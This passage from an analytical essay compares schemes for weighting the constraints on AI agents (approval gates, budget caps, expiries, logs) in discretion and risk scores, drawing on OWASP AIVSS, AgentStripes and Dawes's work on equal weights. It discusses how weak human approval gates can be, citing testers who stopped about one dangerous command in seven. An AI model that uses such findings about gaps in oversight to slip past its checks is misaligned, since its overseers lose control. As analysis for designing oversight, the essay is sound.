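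Lowande and Shipan included qₖ because some experts contradicted themselves more than others, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. But qₖ also gives less influence to an expert who correctly disagrees with the majority. This probably mattered little here, since other estimation methods produced much the same ranking. War ranked highest, followed by military intelligence and trade agreements, and monetary policy ranked lowest.

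To validate the scores, they tested two predictions from theories of presidential power. The first was that presidents should have more discretion in foreign policy than in domestic policy, and the scores were consistent with this. The second was that presidents should act alone more often where they have more discretion. The scores had a correlation of 0.29 with executive orders since 1992, and 0.52 with a broader count that includes proclamations and informal directives. Even a perfect measure of discretion wouldn't have a correlation of 1, because presidents don't use all the discretion they have.

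Scholars who know these theories might repeat them. Lowande and Shipan therefore recalculated the scores without the political scientists and found similar patterns. This check helps, though they concede it would be less persuasive if the legal scholars believed the same theories.

The scores did not correlate with a statute-based measure of federal agencies' discretion. Lowande and Shipan take this as a sign that the scores measured the president's discretion instead. The same result would be worrying for an AI agent, because scores from experts and from written constraints are both supposed to describe the same agent's freedom.

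Their method could also produce weights. The four constraints can occur in 16 combinations, which make 120 pairs of agents, and a scorer could ask experts which agent in each pair is freer. If the panel splits evenly between an agent with only a gate and an agent with only a cap and an expiry, the gate's weight equals the combined weight of the cap and the expiry. Experts don't have to rate the importance of any constraint, and with enough answers the scorer could test whether the constraints' effects are additive. The scale would have no zero, since adding the same amount to every agent's score doesn't change the probability that experts choose one agent over another, so the scorer would still have to ask how much freedom one of the agents has in absolute terms.

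### AIVSS and its ten equal factors

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, runs a project that scores the risks of AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version of its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March 2026. AIVSS starts from CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 rating of how severe a software flaw is, and adds to that rating for features of the agent that make the flaw more dangerous.

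There are ten such features, including autonomy, access to tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and opacity. An assessor scores each as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). Then

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.

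So a scheme that experts built weights the factors equally, although its designers don't seem to think they matter equally. OWASP's table of high-impact factors, which the formula doesn't use, lists autonomy for six of the ten kinds of risk and self-modification for only two.

One of OWASP's examples is an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. The flaw has a CVSS rating of 8.7 and the factors add up to 8, which gives an AIVSS score of 9.7. If the operator requires a person to approve every action, autonomy falls from 1 to 0 and the score falls to 9.6. If the operator instead makes every decision fully traceable, opacity falls from 1 to 0, with the same result. Approval and traceability have the same weight, and neither changes the score much because the flaw already accounts for 8.7 of the 10 points.

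The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. It is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong, meaning validated and consistently enforceable in real use. Strong protections would reduce the same score from 9.7 to 6.5. OWASP says that 0.67, the number with the most influence over this example, is provisional and came from consensus among the designers, who intend to calibrate it with data from real deployments. An assessor could also count an approval gate twice, once as lower autonomy and once as a mitigation.

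OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. Their order is meaningful, but the step from 5 to 6 may represent a different increase in risk from the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore advises against averaging scores or treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4 when both are in the "critical" band. The same problem affects the ten factors that go into the score, because adding them up assumes that going from no memory to partial memory matters as much as going from partial to full autonomy. Swing weighting has a similar requirement, since a rating of 50 has to mean half as much freedom as a rating of 100, but experts at least judge that ratio directly.

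### Two rankings from the same project

OWASP also surveyed the project's contributors in December 2025 about the severity of the ten risks. It treats the results as an outside check on the scoring method, not as weights. The AIVSS document already lists the risks in what it describes as descending order of severity according to experts, but the survey ranking is very different. Cascading failures are third on the list but near the bottom in the survey, while manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions is last on the list but in the survey's top three.

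Untraceability, the risk closest to a missing log, ranked low in both. OWASP suggests that the contributors ranked it low because its harm appears only after something else has failed, not because they thought the harm was small. If so, their rankings partly reflected the order of events. A swing question would have specified what else had already gone wrong.

The average scores for the ten risks were close together, differing by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP argues that this supports a weighted score with several factors. It seems to better support equal weights, which the formula uses. Close averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel rates logging 10 and expiry 0, and the other half does the reverse, both average 5 although nobody thinks they are equal.

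### Ratings by managers

The Degree of Autonomy framework in *Recursive Governance* relies on individual managers instead of a panel. It is meant for financial institutions. The head of the business line that uses an agent rates the harm it could do from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer countersigns. The second rating is the agent's place on the framework's five-step autonomy scale, where 5 means the least human oversight. The risk score is

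risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

The tool score is higher for tools that can make irreversible changes, and it cannot exceed 20. Without that limit, an agent with 60 harmless read-only tools could outrank one that makes serious decisions.

The paper's example trading agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13. The table also shows what its score would be with more oversight.

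| Oversight | Autonomy | Risk score | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews individual actions | 5 | 35.2 | 1 (highest) |
| A person reviews the log daily | 3 | 23.2 | 2 |
| A person approves every action | 1 | 11.2 | 3 (lowest) |

An approval gate would move an agent that executes trades into the same tier as one that only looks up data. That tier would be far too generous if the person approving the trades were as careless as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

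Multiplying impact by autonomy has an advantage over adding them, because a constraint then lowers the score more for an agent with more impact. The gate lowers the trading agent's score by 24 points, but it would lower the score of an agent with an impact of 2 by only 4.8. The discretion formula multiplies r by (1 − f), so a constraint likewise lowers the score more for an agent with more authority.

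But the result depends on how the designers number the levels, which is a matter of convention. An agent rated 10 for impact and 2 for autonomy has a product of 20, less than the 25 of an agent rated 5 on both. If the designers had numbered the second level of autonomy 2.8 instead of 2, the order of the levels would be the same, but the first agent would have a product of 28 and rank higher.

A manager also has a reason to rate an agent's impact low, since agents in the lowest tier face much lighter testing. The countersignature may help with this. The framework's only trial was a simulation with 17 invented agents, so nobody knows how accurate managers' ratings would be.

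### Language models as judges

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reports how well its judges agree on each feature of an agent, which is rare for schemes of this kind. The judges were three Claude models, which used the code and documentation of 30 public agents to rate them on 40 capabilities, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). One of these capabilities is whether consequential actions need approval or face some other limit.

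The researchers set the weights themselves, without outside experts or a structured survey. Control over consequential actions and a limit on the steps, time or money a run can use each have a weight of 3. The ability to trace a run afterwards has a weight of 2.

They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all 40 capabilities it was 0.85, but for ten of them it was below 0.667, the lowest value researchers usually accept even for tentative conclusions.

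Low agreement can have different causes. Alpha was 0.50 for whether somebody else can run the agent, but 74 of the 80 ratings were identical. When nearly all ratings are the same, the agreement expected by chance is high, so a few unusual ratings are enough to lower alpha. Alpha was 0.22 for whether the agent reports its failures, and in this case the judges disagreed about which agents fell short. A scorer should define such a constraint more clearly before weighting it. The judges were much more consistent about which agents lacked adequate control over consequential actions.

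Their judgments also depended on the files they were shown. When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of 30 agents got the same overall level. In a comparison of 22 agents where the panel was new and most of the files had also changed, only 11 did. Members of a human panel should all read the same description of each agent, since different descriptions could lead them to disagree.

High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. As Naik and colleagues acknowledge, agreement within one family of models shows consistency, and three copies of Claude could easily share a mistake. The judges also decided only whether safeguards were present, so their agreement supports using models to code constraints but provides no evidence about how much each constraint should count.

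The weights had very little effect on the agents' final levels. Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights and several other scoring values 2,000 times, and the level never changed for more than one of the 30 agents. The levels depended instead on minimum requirements for a few capabilities, and relaxing the safety requirement changed 13 agents' levels. In a discretion score, the choice of formula could likewise matter more than weights from a months-long survey.

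### How much a log counts against a gate

The schemes imply different relative weights for the constraints. The table sets the approval gate's weight to 1 in each scheme and uses the closest feature where a scheme has no exact match.

| Scheme | Source of the weights | Gate | Budget cap | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | Equal by design | 1 | none | 1 |
| AgentStripes | The researchers' judgment | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
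| Degree of Autonomy | The numbering of its levels | 1 | none | 0.5, with daily review |
| Swing example | Illustrative ratings | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5, with a nightly reading |

Across these schemes, a log gets between half the weight of a gate and the same weight. The schemes measure risk or engineering quality instead of discretion, so their weights don't have to match. Only the swing example weights expiry separately, although AgentStripes counts a time limit on a run together with spending limits.

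### Shared errors and old opinions

The best argument for asking experts is that they can weight constraints that have no data. Someone who has managed passwords and access keys for years will have seen what happens when credentials last too long, even if nobody has run an experiment. Experts can also consider details that a checklist leaves out, such as who reads the log.

Adding more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ, their average opinion is as accurate as that of

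n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.25, that is about 3.5, and no number of extra experts could raise it above 4. People who work on AI agents read the same papers and use the same few products, so some correlation is likely. Recruitment can add to it. Lowande and Shipan found 33 of their 173 scholars through referrals, and experts may well recommend people who think as they do. Published lists aren't always independent either. OWASP has a separate Top 10 of risks for agents, but it is largely based on the AIVSS risks, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation of either.

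Opinions also go out of date. The illustrative panel gave the approval gate 40% of the total weight, while the effect weights, based on Anthropic's 2026 experiment, give it about 13%. Some of that gap could be legitimate, because the effect weight leaves out delay. But an expert who formed an opinion before the experiment may have assumed that people read what they approve.

A scorer could test for this by asking the panel questions with known answers. Before showing them the result, the scorer could ask what share of dangerous commands the testers blocked. An expert who says 90% probably overrates gates, and the scorer could give that person's rating for gates less influence. This tests expertise better than checking agreement with the rest of the panel, which would reward everyone who shared the same wrong assumption.

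The scorer could then show the panel the measurements and ask for the swing ratings again. When rating the gate, the experts would mostly be judging how far the experiment applies to the agent in question. When rating the expiry, they would still be relying on experience, so the scorer should report how widely their ratings vary and the date of the survey.

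## Three agents scored under each scheme

The three invented shopping agents all have r = 0.8. Agent P has an approval gate and a log, Q has a budget cap and an expiry, and R has a budget cap, an expiry and a log. The table shows each scheme's weights and the resulting net discretion scores, assuming each constraint covers every delegated decision.

| Scheme | Gate | Cap | Expiry | Log | P | Q | R |
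|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Enforcement strength | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Measured effect, additive | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Measured effect, multiplicative | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Expert judgment | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Take R under the additive effect weights. Its cap, expiry and log have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9, and all four weights add up to 1.04. So

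f = 0.9 / 1.04 = 0.865

d = 0.8 × (1 − 0.865) = 0.11

The multiplicative version uses the same three numbers differently: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.25.

Only the gate's effect of 0.14 comes from a measurement. The other weights are assumed, so the table can show how the schemes behave but not which kind of agent is really freer.

### What decides the order

R has all of Q's constraints plus a log, so it can't score above Q unless logging has a negative weight. Adding the log removes half of Q's remaining discretion under equal weights, a third under the expert weights and 42% under the additive effect weights. The log's effect was supposed to be 10%, but the additive ceiling forces an agent with all four constraints down to zero, which also pushes the scores of agents with three toward zero. Under the multiplicative formula, the log removes exactly 10% of Q's remaining discretion.

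In the additive schemes, P is freer than Q if

gate + log < cap + expiry

and Q is freer if the inequality goes the other way. Equal weights give a tie. The enforcement weights favour P because the payment provider holds the cap and the expiry while the app holds the gate and the log. The effect weights favour P because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The experts rated the gate highest, so they favour Q.

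P and R both have a log, so its weight doesn't affect how they compare. R is more constrained than P if the cap and the expiry together outweigh the gate. Under the expert weights, the cap and the expiry add up to 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, the same as the gate, so P and R tie at 0.32.

Replacing the parent who reviews P's orders with software could reverse the ranking. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so suppose the gate has an effect of 0.89 instead of 0.14. The multiplicative formula then gives P a score of 0.08, the lowest of the three, and leaves Q at 0.28 and R at 0.25. The additive formula also puts P last, at 0.36, but it raises Q's score from 0.18 to 0.44. Q has no gate and has not changed. Its score rises only because the heavier gate increases the sum of all the weights, so Q's cap and expiry make up a smaller share of the total. An operator who updated the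 weights after a new experiment could easily mistake the higher score for a change in the agent.

### Drawing the weights at random

If nobody knows the right weights, a scorer can draw thousands of sets at random, calculate the scores for each set and count how often each agent comes out ahead. A ranking that holds in nearly every draw depends little on the choice of weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an early use of random weights in psychology. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan generated 10,000 sets for each of several prediction problems, fixing only the direction in which each item counted.

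For three agents and four constraints, the shares can be calculated exactly if every set of four non-negative weights that add up to 1 is equally likely. R is then at least as constrained as Q in every draw. P is more constrained than Q in 50% of draws, because P and Q each have two constraints and neither pair is favored. R is more constrained than P in 75% of draws, because P comes out ahead only when the gate weighs more than the cap and the expiry together. The chance of that is a quarter, the same as the chance that one particular piece of a stick broken at random into three is longer than the other two combined.

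The 75% figure depends a little on what "at random" means. If the scorer draws each weight separately, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, R is more constrained than P in 83% of draws. With the bell-shaped distribution that Dawes and Corrigan used, the figure is 78%. All three are shares of possible weight sets, not probabilities that R really is more constrained, because nobody has shown that every set of weights is equally plausible.

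Even weak evidence about the weights can change these shares a lot. The table shows the shares when the scorer keeps only the draws that fit a belief about the order of the weights.

| Draws kept | P freer than Q | R more constrained than P |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 75% |
| Log has the lowest weight | 75% | 80% |
| Log lowest, gate highest | 25% | 40% |
| Log lowest, gate not highest | 100% | 100% |

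If the log has the lowest weight, the scorer may only need to know whether the gate restricts the agent more than either the cap or the expiry does. If it doesn't, P is the freest agent and R the least free, whatever the exact weights are. Otherwise, the order stays uncertain and better measurements would be worthwhile.

### The statistical case for equal weights

Random weights and equal weights both predict surprisingly well. Dawes compared several ways of combining the same information, such as test scores and grades, to predict an outcome. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes. "Inferred" weights best reproduce the judges' own predictions. "Fitted" weights best predicted the outcome in one set of cases and were then tested on others.

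| Outcome predicted | Judges | Inferred | Random | Equal | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

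Equal weights did better than the judges every time, and better than the weights inferred from the judges. (The judges' 0.19 in the last row is shaky because it rests on only 23 of the students.) Fitted weights did best only for the psychiatric patients, where there were about 78 patients for each of the 11 test scores. With few cases, fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample that don't recur. Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per item to do better than equal ones.

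This is also indirect evidence against expert weights. Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but the features they had coded did. By the same reasoning, people who know agents should decide which constraints to list, but the scorer should be more doubtful about their weights. In swing weighting, experts at least state their trade-offs directly, whereas the judges' weights in these studies were inferred from their predictions.

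In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to prove that equal weights lose little predictive accuracy. Suppose k unrelated items predict an outcome, every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and each item's correct weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Using 0.5 for every item then gets each weight wrong by at most 0.25. Wainer calculates an expected loss of less than k/96 of the outcome's variance. The derivation seems to leave out a division by the width of the interval, and the correct figure is k/48, twice as large, or about 8% of the variance for four items.

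Whether an 8% loss is small depends on how much of the variance the items explain. Wainer notes that the result holds for any interval of the same width. If the correct weights lie between 0 and 0.5, four unrelated items explain a third of the variance on average, so the 8% loss is about a quarter of what the correct weights would have explained. Wainer's conclusion that unequal weights are very rarely needed for prediction therefore seems too strong for a short list of unrelated items. Wainer also acknowledges that Einhorn and Hogarth, who otherwise favour equal weights, don't support them when a large sample shows that the true weights differ.

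*Promoting sustainable public finances in the European Union* (Bergman, Hutchison and Jensen, 2016) also used equal weights, adding up 28 features of national fiscal rules while acknowledging that some may matter more than others. Separate results for each type of rule suggested that some worked better than others. A one-point increase in strength, on a scale from 0 to 4, was associated with an improvement in the budget balance of about 0.5% of GDP for balanced budget rules and no improvement for revenue rules.

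### Whether the four constraints qualify

Equal weights work well in these studies under certain conditions, one of which is that every item must affect the score in the same direction. The four constraints mostly meet this condition, because adding a gate, a cap, an expiry or a log rarely gives an agent more freedom. A very short expiry can be an exception if it tires the people who have to renew it. Wainer also advises dropping items that have very little influence, so the list should exclude a log that nobody can read.

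The items should also be positively correlated, or at least not negatively correlated. Dawes illustrates this with two scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate at 0.80 even if X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlated at 0.5, the two scores would correlate at 0.93, and the choice between them would hardly matter. If X and Y correlated at −0.5, the scores would correlate at 0.50, and at −0.8 the scores would be uncorrelated.

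Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for agents. The correlation between gates and caps would be negative if operators treat the two as alternatives, and it is −1 among P, Q and R.

Even without negative correlations, two weighting schemes can agree closely across many agents and still disagree about a particular pair. If the four constraints were unrelated and equally common, scores under equal weights would correlate at 0.95 with scores under the enforcement weights, 0.94 with the expert weights and 0.86 with the additive effect weights. The choice of weights might therefore matter little to a researcher studying thousands of agents, but it would matter to a family choosing between P and Q, which tie under equal weights and differ by more than 0.4 under the effect weights.

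Dawes also insists that items be standardized before they are weighted equally. This matters for test scores and grades, which have different units, but it would weight constraints coded 0 or 1 oddly. In the hypothetical survey, 90 of 100 agents kept logs and only 20 had gates. Standardizing divides each item by its standard deviation, which is smallest for logs because nearly every agent keeps them. Logging would then carry 34% of the total weight, the gate 25%, the expiry 21% and the cap 20%. So Epstein and O'Halloran's equal weights, which count each category as one, aren't quite the equal weights that Dawes tested. The plain count is probably better for agents, because the freedom that a log removes from one agent doesn't depend on how many other agents keep logs.

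The four constraints most clearly meet the condition of scarce data. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting four weights would take 60 to 80 agents, each with a measurement of how much freedom it really had. Lists that long exist, but without those measurements. Dawes notes that a graduate school can't wait twenty years to see how its applicants' careers turn out, so he suggests that it choose sensible items, make sure they point the right way and add them up. This is reasonable advice, but his evidence comes from cases where somebody could check the predictions. Without a measured outcome, nobody can tell whether equal weights for agents would beat fitted weights, as they did for the students' grades, or do worse, as they did for the psychiatric patients.

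Using equal weights can also settle an argument. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, which critics said would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman, whose study Dawes recounts, asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count. The researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, and the city council accepted it.

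Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others was worse than some bullet on at least one measure and better on none. Any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. Likewise, a family that wants the most constrained agent can rule out Q without discussing weights, because R has all of Q's constraints and one more. Only the choice between P and R requires a judgment about the gate.

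### Stated weight and real influence

Agreeing on weights doesn't settle how much each constraint will influence the scores. For its Fiscal Advocacy Index, the OECD cites a later edition of the handbook on composite indicators that Hoffmann and Giovannini (2005), for the OECD, wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It also had an expert group advise on the weights. Such advice can settle the weights, but *Weighting*, a chapter in an online guide to building indices, warns that weights "do not directly translate into importance". One way to measure an item's importance is by its correlation with the finished score.

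The hypothetical survey shows how far the two can differ. If the four constraints are unrelated and the scorer uses the expert weights, each constraint's share of the variation in f is proportional to w²p(1 − p), where w is its weight and p is the fraction of agents that have it.

| Constraint | Agents that have it | Stated weight | Share of the variation in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | 20% | 40% | 51% |
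| Budget cap | 50% | 25% | 31% |
| Expiry | 40% | 15% | 11% |
| Logging | 90% | 20% | 7% |

Logging has a higher weight than expiry but less influence on the ranking, because it rarely distinguishes one agent from another. If every agent kept a log, logging would have no influence.

Correlations between constraints can widen the gap. Suppose every agent on a platform has either a gate or a cap, but not both. With equal weights, each agent gets one point from the pair, so neither constraint affects the ranking, even though together they carry half the weight. If the scorer raises the gate's weight, agents with a gate will look more constrained and agents with a cap will look freer. Raising the cap's weight does the reverse. No non-negative weights can make both constraints correlate with lower discretion scores across the platform.

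This seems to be common in published indices. *Ratings and Rankings* compares stated weights with a statistical measure of each item's influence and finds that they hardly ever match. In most of the cases it examines, the items are correlated in such a way that no set of non-negative weights would give them the importance the developers intended. It proposes a statistic that would show users the size of the gap.

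Combining items can also hide differences that the separate scores would show. P and Q, for example, have no constraint in common but tie under equal weights. The OECD's *Sub-central Governments (SCG) Fiscal Rules Indicator* combines 14 lower-level indicators into scores for four policy objectives, and these into one number from 0 to 10. *Fiscal Consolidation Across Government Levels*, which updated the indicator, reports that the overall number varies little between countries, while scores for the individual objectives vary much more. Rules that serve one objective can work against another, so the differences partly cancel.

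For net discretion, it would usually be a mistake to adjust the weights until each constraint had the intended influence on the ranking, because each agent's score would again depend on which constraints the other agents have. The influence figures are still worth publishing beside a ranking, because they show which constraints produced it.
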